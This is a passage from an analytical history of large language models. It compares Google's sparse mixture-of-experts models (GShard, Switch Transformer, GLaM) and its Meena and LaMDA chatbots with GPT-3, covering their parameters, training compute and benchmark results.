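The largest model trained in four days on 2,048 cores, while the dense model took about six weeks on the same number and scored 7.4 points lower. But the total number of parameters was a poor guide to quality. The 150-billion-parameter model beat the 200-billion one because it had three times as many layers, and increasing its parameters fourfold, to 600 billion, added only 0.6 points.

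Sparsity explains only part of the tenfold saving in chip time. In *GLaM*, a later Google paper, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) count 1.5 billion active parameters (those used to process a given token) in the largest GShard model, about two thirds of the dense model's 2.3 billion. Even with its slightly longer training, the dense model should have needed only about twice as much computation. Most of the gap probably comes from how efficiently the two systems used the chips.

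The dense run also shows how much computing a translation project at Google could get for one experiment. A full TPUv3 pod running for six weeks at half its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, more than half of what GPT-3's training took. The translation model evidently used the pod much less efficiently than that.

Lepikhin and colleagues also built a model with 60 layers and a trillion parameters. Because of problems with numerical stability, they could train it only with careful manual attention. They left its results out of the paper because the results would have been hard to reproduce.

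### One expert per token

In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) applied the same idea to T5. Its models learned to fill in words removed from C4, the web text used to train T5. Shazeer had conjectured in 2017 that a gating network could learn only if it compared at least two experts for each token, but the Switch Transformer sends each token to just one.

The layer multiplies the expert's output by its probability, which for "the" in the example above is 0.50. This is enough for training to adjust the gating network, because changing the probability changes the output. Using one expert per token also roughly halves the capacity each expert needs and reduces communication.

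But overflow becomes a bigger risk. If A to D could process only one token each, "dog" and "barked" would both overflow. Engineers can add spare capacity, but this uses more memory and wastes computation. With the auxiliary loss, typically under 1% of tokens overflowed.

Fedus and colleagues compared routing each token to one expert with routing it to two, on identical hardware, with 128 experts per layer and no spare capacity. The model using one expert per token reached a chosen level of quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 80.1 hours for the model using two and 131.1 hours for a dense T5 with about 740 million parameters.

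The team also had to keep training stable. GShard had used 32-bit numbers throughout, but 16-bit numbers are faster. A 32-expert model that used only 16-bit numbers became unstable and ended a short run with a loss of 3.78. Using 32-bit numbers only for the gating calculation inside each core brought the loss down to 1.716 without reducing speed. Starting from smaller random parameters lowered the average loss after 3,500 steps from 3.60 to 2.72 and made repeated runs far more alike. A model with so many parameters can easily memorise a small set of examples, so during fine-tuning the team randomly switched off 40% of the values inside the experts at each step, compared with 10% elsewhere.

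In the most striking result for speed, a small Switch Transformer with 64 experts per layer matched the quality of a 223-million-parameter T5 in a seventh of the training time, using the same computation per token.

The team also trained two giant versions, with these results after 500,000 steps:

| Model | Parameters | Computation per text (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, third largest | 0.7 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.350 |
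| T5, largest | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-C, the larger version, had 2,048 experts in each sparse layer. It needed only about a seventh as much computation per text as the largest T5, reached the same loss about four times as fast, and showed no instability. Switch-XXL, which did about seven times as much computation per text as Switch-C, was sometimes unstable, and the team did not train it for the full million steps that T5 received.

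Lower loss did not always mean better results after fine-tuning. A partly trained Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, below T5's 89.3. On SQuAD, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6, although the two had similar losses. The sparse design did better on factual questions, scoring 47.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 42.9% for a T5 that also had no special pretraining for such questions. Extra experts seem to help a model store facts more than they help it reason, though Fedus and colleagues called the relationship poorly understood.

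### Why the parameter counts aren't comparable with GPT-3's

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that 0.1% of the Switch Transformer's parameters are active for each token. The table combines active parameter counts from Du and colleagues with estimates of the electricity used in training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training energy |
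|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 24 MWh |
| Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 179 MWh |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 456 MWh |

Switch-C has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a hundredth as many for each token. GPT-3 also took far more energy to train than either of Google's earlier sparse models, which suggests that it took far more computation, although energy is only a rough guide because chips and data centres vary in efficiency.

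Neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough to compare a sparse model with a dense one, because idle parameters and extra computation both improve results. On the billion-word benchmark in 2017, a sparse model with 4,096 experts slightly beat a dense LSTM that did 17 times as much computation per word. When Shazeer and colleagues raised the sparse model's computation 16-fold and kept the number of parameters in the experts about the same, perplexity fell from 34.1 to 28.0.

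On the same text, Switch-C had a loss of 1.096 after 250,000 steps, almost exactly what the largest T5 reached after 500,000. So a model with 1.6 trillion sparse parameters predicted text somewhat better than one with 11 billion dense parameters. That was useful progress on T5, but it didn't make Switch-C a rival to GPT-3. Lepikhin and colleagues had warned against "mere parameter counting" seven months earlier.

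### GLaM adopts GPT-3's method

Google introduced GLaM (Generalist Language Model) in December 2021. It was the first of these giant sparse models to share GPT-3's basic design and purpose. Google built it as a decoder without an encoder, trained it on general text from left to right, and tested it with prompts. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who had pretrained LSTMs together in 2015, helped develop it.

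Every other layer of GLaM has 64 experts, and each token goes to two of them, so about 8% of the model's parameters are active for each token. Each expert is much larger than those in the Switch Transformer and doesn't fit on a single TPU core.

Du and colleagues used 29 of OpenAI's test sets for GPT-3, leaving out those for arithmetic, unscrambling words and translation. The table gives average scores.

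| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| One | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| A few | 65.2 | 68.1 |

On TriviaQA, GLaM got 75.0% right with one example in its prompt, and GPT-3 got 71.2% with 64.

GLaM needs 180 billion FLOP to process a token and GPT-3 needs 350 billion, so sparsity roughly halved the computation per token. But Google trained GLaM on about 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3. If training takes three times the computation of running the model, the total is 3 × (180 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^9), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3's. Training GLaM still used only about a third as much energy as training GPT-3, and most of that saving must have come from newer chips and better software. An earlier version of GLaM, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored slightly higher than GPT-3 with about half the training computation, which is a better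 measure of the gain from sparsity.

Some of that gain may come from the data. Google trained a classifier to pick out web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and other selected sites. A smaller model did better with 143 billion tokens of this filtered web text than with an unfiltered pool of about 7 trillion. Du and colleagues therefore trained dense models on GLaM's data, including one with 137 billion parameters. At small sizes, sparse and dense models with similar computation per token did about equally well, but at larger sizes the sparse ones did better. Because these models shared the same data, this comparison is stronger evidence for the sparse design than GLaM's lead over GPT-3 is.

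A sparse model still has to keep all its parameters in memory. At two bytes each, GLaM's take up 2.4 TB and GPT-3's 350 GB. Running GLaM therefore requires many chips, and Du and colleagues acknowledged that this raises the cost of serving it when traffic is low.

GLaM took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but it doesn't count as a GPT-scale model here because it isn't dense. It also came 19 months after GPT-3 and borrowed OpenAI's tests and prompting method, so it can't show that Google would have built a general model for prompting without GPT-3's example.

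### Was sparsity a distraction?

Gwern Branwen regards mixtures of experts as a distraction from scaling up dense models. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Branwen described their use until then as "parlor tricks to cheap out on compute", with parameter counts that impressed only people who didn't understand them. But Branwen expected sparsity to become useful for models that handle very different material, such as video and computer code, because running the same parameters on both would be wasteful.

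The criticism of parameter counts is fair when applied to GShard and Switch-C. Ranking models by total parameters in January 2021 would have put Google far ahead of OpenAI, even though Google's largest model was an improved T5.

It is harder to show that sparse models held Google back. To do so, they would have had to take chips or people away from a large dense model. They probably didn't take chips, since GShard's largest run used a tenth of the chip time of its own dense baseline. It is more plausible that they took people, since Shazeer, who proposed a dense model with 100 billion parameters in slides from 2018, went on to work on both GShard and the Switch Transformer. But Google may have had no dense project for Shazeer to join.

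Sparse models perform better than dense ones for the same amount of computation, as the tests against T5 and GLaM's dense counterparts show. Fedus and colleagues thought that others had been slow to adopt them because dense models were doing so well, and because sparse ones were complicated, hard to train and needed a lot of communication between chips, which are problems that engineers can reduce.

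Sparse models have since become common, at least among models with public designs. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has about a trillion and uses 32 billion. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has built software for training mixtures of experts with trillions of parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, describes it as one of the core systems behind the institute's next family of open models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts for their flagship models, so outsiders can't say how widespread the design is among the leading models.

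These later models differ considerably from the Switch Transformer. In a note added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen points to a trend towards using many small experts at once alongside an always-active dense core, and calls the best sparse models of 2025 "scarcely recognizable" as relatives of Switch. DeepSeek-V3 fits this description, since its sparse layers send each token to 8 of 256 small experts and to one shared expert that every token uses.

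The later models also do far more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token and Kimi K2 about 3%, compared with 8% for GLaM and 0.1% for the Switch Transformer. Google's researchers were right early on that sparse models could be better and cheaper, but until GLaM, their largest ones used too little computation per token to compete with GPT-3.

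## What did Meena and LaMDA show about scale and conversation?

While some Google researchers worked on sparse models, another group at Google Brain trained a dense one to hold conversations. They introduced the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. It has only 2.6 billion parameters, but its developers used it to argue that a neural network could learn to talk like a person simply by getting better at predicting the next token. Several of them later built LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters and was a much larger test of that argument.

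In 2020, many chatbots that could discuss any subject were complicated systems of hand-written rules, stored replies and other components. Adiwardana and colleagues asked whether developers could instead make a single neural network bigger.

### How Meena worked

Meena's training text came from public social media threads. A message can have several replies, so each thread branches like a tree, and any path down the tree is a conversation. The network was trained to predict each message in a conversation from up to seven earlier ones. Before training, a program deleted messages that contained web links, came from accounts with "bot" in their names or were classified as offensive, along with all the replies below them. This left 867 million examples with 40 billion words, or 61 billion tokens. GPT-2's training text was less than an eighth of that size.

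Meena has one encoder block, which reads the conversation, and 13 decoder blocks, which write the reply. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) report in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that a more powerful decoder was the key to better conversation. The blocks use the Evolved Transformer design, which an automated search had found by trying variations on the Transformer. Each block is about twice as deep as an ordinary Transformer layer. Meena reached a perplexity of 10.2, while the largest ordinary Transformer the team tried reached 10.7 after the same number of steps.

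Training Meena took 30 days on a full TPUv3 pod with 2,048 cores. The network went through its 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. It was large enough to overfit that data, so the team randomly switched off 10% of the values in parts of the network during training. A larger model would probably have needed more conversations as well as more chips.

Meena was trained only to predict the next token, so it still needed a method for choosing which tokens to write. Searching for the most probable reply gave dull results. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", this method produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and many variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The team instead sampled 20 replies at random, according to the model's probabilities, and kept the most probable one.

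Before drawing each token, the program divides the scores by a number called the temperature, here 0.88, and then applies softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the division raises the first one's probability from 73% to 76%. A lower temperature favours common words, and a higher one allows more unusual words but more mistakes.

### Does it make sense, and is it specific?

To measure how human-like a chatbot is, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in its context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If one speaker says "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific.

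The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) averages the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. The team included specificity because a chatbot can make sense by being vague. To demonstrate this, they wrote GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

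These figures come from a static test, in which each chatbot had to continue the same 1,477 short conversations. In a second, interactive test, people chatted with each chatbot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. In the static test, workers agreed with one another on about 76% of judgements about sense and 66% of those about specificity, so the scores are partly subjective. The interactive test gave these results:

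| Speaker | SSA |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, base version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

People lost points mostly for being vague. Of their remarks, 97% made sense but only 75% were specific.

The two versions of Meena use the same network. Sampling each token from only the 40 most probable, with a temperature of 1, added two points. The other five came from a rule that discards any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. In about a third of conversations, the base version had started to repeat itself towards the end, and in one it repeatedly said that it would love to go to Japan. The full version also filters out replies that may be offensive.

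The rivals may have been better than their scores suggest. The team had to write its own program for choosing DialoGPT's words. It used a free web version of Mitsuku rather than the version that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots. XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot, is designed to keep users engaged over the long term, and the version available for testing had reduced capabilities.

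### From perplexity to larger models

Human ratings take time to collect, so developers want a measure that a computer can calculate. Adiwardana and colleagues found that perplexity worked well. They compared perplexity with SSA in the interactive test for eight versions of Meena, which differed in number of layers, length of training and other settings. The versions that predicted text better also had higher SSA, and a straight line relating the two measures accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93).

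This amounted to an argument for larger models. Training lowers perplexity directly, and more parameters, data and computation usually lower it further. If lower perplexity also makes for better conversation, developers can improve a chatbot by scaling it up, without inventing new components. The Meena paper describes human-level SSA as "potentially within reach". Adiwardana and Luong planned to keep lowering perplexity through "algorithms, architectures, data, and compute".

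In the same month, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws. The Meena paper had no such formulas, but it had evidence that a lower loss made a model better at conversation. OpenAI's case for GPT-3 needed both the formulas and this kind of evidence. Brown and colleagues expected few-shot abilities to grow because loss improves smoothly with scale and "correlates well with many downstream tasks". So before GPT-3, a team at Google was reasoning in much the same way as OpenAI, but only about conversation.

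The comparison covered only eight versions, which differed in several respects at once, so it didn't isolate the effect of size. Adiwardana and colleagues didn't know whether the trend would continue below a perplexity of 10.2. They acknowledged that their static test had no arithmetic and no factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. The interactive conversations may have been too short for deep subjects and may have given too much weight to greetings and goodbyes. The team suggested that future tests might cover humour, empathy and reasoning.

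Branwen's objection that no one could tell from GPT-3's raw scores what it could write applies to perplexity in general. A commenter in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* adds that even OpenAI's researchers couldn't have predicted in 2015 how large a model would have to be to show such abilities. Meena's developers could relate perplexity to an ability because they had already decided which ability to measure. They could not have predicted from their graph that a larger model would learn to translate from a few examples.

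### Facebook's challenge

In April 2020, Facebook researchers published a rival chatbot called Blender. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) complained that Google had not released Meena, the static test, or the exact wording of the questions to raters. This made it hard for anyone else to check the results or compare another chatbot fairly with Meena.

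They also objected that Google employees had held the conversations with Meena and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since the published logs contain phrases such as "Hi Meena!" But according to the Meena paper, by Adiwardana and colleagues, crowd workers chatted with Meena, while employees held the conversations with Mitsuku, XiaoIce and one another. The paper does confirm that the workers knew they were rating an experimental chatbot, which may have influenced their judgements.

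Roller and colleagues compared Meena with a Facebook model, using logs that Google had published after removing some toxic conversations. Raters read one conversation with each model, then chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation or which sounded more human. The table shows how often they chose the Facebook model.

| Facebook model | Preferred for a long conversation | Sounds more human |
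|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 50% | 46% |
| 90 million, fine-tuned, minimum length | 61% | 59% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, minimum length | 67% | 66% |

Facebook fine-tuned these models on conversations in which crowd workers showed personality, knowledge and empathy. Facebook also required each of the models' replies to be at least 20 tokens long. Meena's replies averaged about 10 tokens, and people's about 18.

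Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter model roughly follows Meena's design, so its size can't explain why raters preferred it to Meena. When Facebook removed the minimum length for replies, the same network with the same perplexity did no better than Meena. Even the 90-million-parameter model, about a thirtieth of Meena's size, beat Meena on the question about long conversations. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion one, but raters found it less engaging and about equally human.

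Facebook's results show that perplexity is far from the only thing that matters, but they don't contradict Meena's graph, because Adiwardana and colleagues used the same method of choosing words for every version they plotted. Sounding engaging is also different from making sense and being specific, which is what SSA measures. When Facebook's raters compared Meena with people, they preferred the people for a long conversation 72% of the time, even though Meena's SSA was only seven points below the human score. SSA therefore missed much of what people want from a conversation.

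Facebook's test also had weaknesses. The company's best model almost tied with people, at 49% to 51%, but Roller and colleagues did not believe they were close to solving the problem. The test's short conversations rarely exposed the model's tendency to repeat itself, forget what the user had said and invent facts.

### LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, in May 2021. In a demonstration, it spoke as a paper plane and as Pluto, which complained of being under-appreciated, according to The Next Web (2021). Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, presented the model as building on the research behind Meena. A technical paper followed in January 2022.

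*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a dense, decoder-only Transformer with 64 layers. The model has the same basic design as GPT-3 and about 50 times as many parameters as Meena. The paper also cites GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws as inspiration for its study of model size, so LaMDA is weaker evidence than Meena of where Google was going by itself.

LaMDA's training data contain 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's. Half of the data are dialogue from public forums. C4 (the web text used to train T5), English Wikipedia and programming websites each make up 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% comes from other web pages, half of them not in English. The team chose this mixture to make LaMDA good at conversation while keeping its ability to do other tasks, such as writing code.

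LaMDA's pretraining took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPUv3 chips, the same number as in Meena's pod, and by the paper's estimate used slightly more computation than GPT-3. Its three million steps, at about 256,000 tokens each, covered roughly 770 billion of the dataset's 2.81 trillion tokens.

Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on human judgements, which Google had not done with Meena. They kept sensibleness and specificity as quality measures and added interestingness, because a reply can satisfy the other two and still be useless. Their example of such a reply is "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it."

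Crowd workers rated LaMDA's replies in 6,400 conversations for quality and in 8,000 for safety. The safety rules forbade slurs, medical and financial advice, and instructions for causing harm, among other things. In some of the conversations, people tried to make LaMDA break these rules. The fine-tuning data totaled less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

LaMDA uses what it learned from the ratings to choose its own replies:

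1. It writes several candidate replies.
2. The same network rates each one. To find out whether a reply makes sense, the program adds the word "sensible" after it and looks up the probability that the next token is "1". This is cheap, because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply.
3. The program discards replies that are too likely to be unsafe.
4. It ranks the remaining replies by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and picks the highest.

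Suppose LaMDA gives one reply a probability of 0.9 of being sensible, 0.3 of being specific and 0.1 of being interesting. Sensibleness counts three times, so the reply scores 3.1. A reply with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 3.6 and ranks higher. It also outranks a livelier but less coherent reply with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which scores 3.3.

A model that converses well can still invent facts. Thoppilan and colleagues call a factual claim "grounded" if an authoritative source supports it. They doubted that a larger model alone would keep LaMDA's claims grounded, because some facts, such as people's ages, keep changing. So they gave LaMDA access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowd workers looked up the claims in its replies and corrected them, and the team fine-tuned LaMDA to do the same.

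LaMDA now drafts a reply and can revise it before answering. If the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, LaMDA can look up his age, get 35 and correct the sentence. In a real conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft described her as an inspiration for the painter Joan Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced this with a remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement and added a link.

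### What scale improved and what it didn't

The team tested models of three sizes before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of replies from the smallest and largest models that met each standard. The groundedness percentages cover only replies that make factual claims.

| | 2 billion, pretrained | 137 billion, pretrained | 2 billion, fine-tuned | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
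| Sensible | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |

Without fine-tuning, making the model nearly 70 times larger added only three to five points on every measure except groundedness, which rose by 13, perhaps because larger models can memorise more obscure facts. Fine-tuning helped more, enough for the smallest model to beat the largest one without it on every measure in the table except groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that matching LaMDA's 92.3% for sensibleness without fine-tuning might take a model several orders of magnitude larger.

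Size mattered more after fine-tuning. Between the smallest and largest fine-tuned models, sensibleness rose by more than 10 points and groundedness by 20. Larger models seem to have learned more from the same human judgements.

Safety is the clearest example of why low perplexity isn't enough. The training text contains both safe and unsafe remarks, and a model that predicts this text better also predicts the unsafe remarks better. Without fine-tuning, the model isn't trained to favor the safe ones.

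A comparison with Meena also counts against relying on size. The largest pretrained model's sensible and specific scores average to an SSA of 65%, while the base version of Meena had scored 74% on the same 1,477 conversations. Both models sampled from the 40 most probable tokens and picked the best of a set of replies. Different workers rated them under somewhat different rules, so the gap may not be real, but the scores give no sign that 50 times as many parameters made a better conversation partner. Meena's training on nothing but conversations may have made up for its smaller size.

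The fine-tuned LaMDA came close to the crowd workers on quality, and its responses were more interesting than theirs. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that this might be a low bar, since the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. LaMDA remained well behind the workers on safety, and on groundedness when the workers could use the search tools. It also made simple mistakes, such as replying that 6 apples were left when a user with 184,624 gave away 18,371.

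### Conversation partner or text predictor?

GPT-3 and LaMDA are similar networks with different purposes. OpenAI left GPT-3 as a general text predictor that users steer with prompts. Brown and colleagues avoided fine-tuning it because fine-tuning needs labelled examples and may teach a model the quirks of those examples. Google fine-tuned LaMDA for one broad task, conversation, and judged it mainly on that.

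Meena was further from GPT-3. It had been trained only to reply to messages, so it would probably have treated a few-shot prompt, such as a list of translations, as a message to answer. Its encoder could take at most 128 tokens, while GPT-3 could take 2,048. A larger Meena would have given better replies, but to get something like GPT-3, its developers would also have had to change its training data and increase its input length.

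LaMDA needed less changing. Thoppilan and colleagues gave it the opening line "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" and it then answered questions as the mountain. They compared this to prompting GPT-3. Workers judged 91% of its replies to be in character and 65% to be helpful. With the same opening line, the pretrained model stayed in character in 85% of its replies but was helpful in only 18%.

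The ability to pick up a role from a prompt therefore came mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning made the answers useful. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA was a general language model that other Google teams used for research on tasks such as writing programs (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022, *LaMDA*).

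## How close was Google to GPT-3 in May 2020, and when did it catch up?

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Google had already trained T5, Meena and GShard. Meena had the fewest parameters of the three, and GShard had more than three times as many as GPT-3. The order is very different when the models are ranked by total training computation. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, calculated that computation in April 2021 to estimate carbon emissions, using figures for GPT-3 that OpenAI gave them. Their paper does not list training data, so the training data column comes from the papers on each model.

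| Model | When it ran | Parameters | Used per token | Training data | Total FLOP | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 11 billion | 1 trillion tokens, mostly web text | 4.05 × 10^22 | 86 |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 61 billion tokens of conversation, 164 times over | 1.12 × 10^23 | 232 |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 trillion tokens of translations | 1.33 × 10^22 | 24 |
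| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | Web text (C4) | 8.22 × 10^22 | 179 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1,287 |

Meena took about 36% as much computation to train as GPT-3, and Google published it four months earlier. GShard has over 200 times as many parameters as Meena but took less than an eighth as much computation as Meena and about a twenty-fourth as much as GPT-3. Google's *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint* calls GShard and Switch Transformer the largest models the company had ever created, which is true by parameter count, but Meena took more computation than either.

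For Google's models, Patterson and colleagues multiplied the measured speed of each chip by the number of chips and the training time. Meena ran at 42.3 × 10^12 operations per second on each of 1,024 chips for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, for a total of 1.12 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI calculated GPT-3's total from its parameters and training tokens. The two methods can give somewhat different results. For T5, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI calculated 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth less than Google measured. They counted only half of T5's parameters for each token, whereas Patterson and colleagues list all of them as active.

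The energy column overstates GPT-3's lead. GPT-3 used 5.5 times as much energy as Meena for 2.8 times the computation, because OpenAI's graphics processors did only about half as many operations per unit of energy as Google's TPUs. Electricity was no obstacle for Google, since all four of its runs together used less than 0.005% of the energy the company consumed in 2019.

### Was Meena a GPT-scale model?

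To count as GPT-scale, a model has to be dense and autoregressive, learn from general text and take at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

Meena is dense and autoregressive, but it isn't a pure language model like GPT-3. A small encoder processes the earlier messages, and then Meena generates its reply from left to right. GPT-3 has no encoder and learns to predict every token of a document.

Meena passes the computation threshold of 10^23 FLOP by only 12%. Adiwardana and colleagues report that training covered about 10 trillion tokens. If every token had passed through the whole network, the usual rule would give 6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × 10^13, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But their count allows 128 tokens for the encoder and 128 for the decoder in each example. If each token passed through only one of the two, the total would be half as much, 0.8 × 10^23, which is below the threshold. The measured figure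 of 1.12 × 10^23 lies between these estimates and is better evidence than either, but its margin over the threshold is too small to put much weight on.

Meena clearly fails the test of general text because Google trained it only on social media conversations. Google also filtered out any message longer than 128 tokens and any in which letters made up less than 70% of the characters. The training data therefore contained no long articles, and it would have contained little computer code or arithmetic.

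The more interesting fact about Meena is how its team spent the computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 family includes a model of almost the same size, with 2.7 billion parameters, which took 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens. Meena took 23 times as much because it went through its conversations again and again. With the same computation and GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, Google could have trained a dense decoder with about 62 billion parameters:

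(1.12 × 10^23) / (6 × 300 × 10^9) ≈ 62 × 10^9

That would have been nearly five times the size of OpenAI's second-largest GPT-3 model, and Google would have had it before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

### What Google lacked in May 2020

Google had enough chips. At the speed Patterson and colleagues measured for Meena, one TPUv3 pod of 1,024 chips would have taken 84 days to do as much computation as GPT-3's training. Google later trained LaMDA on the same number of these chips much more efficiently, and at that speed the same computation would have taken 51 days. DeepMind had also done very large training runs for other purposes. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found in *Who is leading in AI?* that Google's laboratories had led in training computation for much of the 2010s, and that OpenAI had to catch up with the level set by DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go.

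Google was not short of text either. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web pages down to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. Google's C4, which it had built for T5 the year before, was about 750 gigabytes. OpenAI took more care over the mixture, though. It used a classifier to favour pages that resembled good writing, and it sampled Wikipedia and a collection of recommended web pages about three times each while using less than half of the filtered crawl.

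Google didn't have a dense decoder anywhere near GPT-3's size, trained on general text. Its largest dense language model, T5, had a sixteenth as many parameters and was trained to fill gaps in text. The Mesh-TensorFlow language model of 2018 was closer in design but less than half the size of T5. Keeping a model stable through 12 weeks of training is also much harder than calculating how long a pod would need. Google's engineers had run into instability with very deep networks and with their trillion-parameter version of GShard, so a first attempt at 175 billion dense parameters might well have failed.

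Google also had no demonstration that few-shot prompting worked. At the start of 2020, the best public evidence was weak and came from GPT-2. Brown and colleagues note that GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, far below GPT-3's later score.

A convincing demonstration didn't necessarily require 175 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, OpenAI put completed examples in the prompt, such as:

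Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob

The examples showed the model that it should write exactly one word. With this format, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, which held the previous record of 68.0%. The full GPT-3 reached 86.4%, but the examples lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy by almost 20%.

LAMBADA suits this method unusually well, and on most tests examples helped much less at 2.7 billion parameters than at 175 billion. Even so, Google could have trained a model that showed the first signs of few-shot prompting with less than a twentieth of the compute it used for Meena. It would have had to train an ordinary decoder on general text and think of testing it with examples in the prompt.

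### LaMDA's base model goes to work

LaMDA's base model, before any fine-tuning for conversation, was the first model from Google outside DeepMind to meet all four criteria. It is a dense decoder with 137 billion parameters, and half its training data is general text rather than dialogue. Thoppilan and colleagues calculated from the speed of the chips that training took 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, 13% more than GPT-3, and 451 MWh. The paper's step count and batch size would imply about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but that is slightly more than the chips could have done at full speed in the 57.7 days of training, so the lower figure is more believable.

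Google's work on sparse models also helped it train LaMDA's base model, which engineers split across chips using GSPMD, a system developed from GShard.

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 without giving its size, so the version it demonstrated may have had fewer than the 137 billion parameters reported later. A model of that size was in print by August, when *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reported tests of whether such models could write short programs. The model had the same size and design as LaMDA's base model, and its training dataset also contained 2.81 trillion tokens. LaMDA's developers later confirmed that other Google teams had used their model for writing programs. Pretraining took nearly two months, so it must have begun by mid-June 2021, and probably well before that.

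Austin and colleagues prompted the model the way OpenAI had prompted GPT-3. Each prompt contained a few solved problems, then a description of a new one and three tests that the model's program had to pass. One problem was to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. For example, 73 qualifies because 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. The model wrote a program that reversed the digits and made the comparison.

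The model wrote 80 programs for each problem in the test set, and at least one of them passed for 59.6% of the problems. This scoring is generous, but the model had no special training in programming, and websites containing code supplied less than 1% of its tokens. The share of problems solved rose steadily with model size from 244 million parameters upward. The largest model's success rate rose from 30% to 65% when a person gave it hints over four turns of conversation. The model was much worse at predicting what a given program would output.

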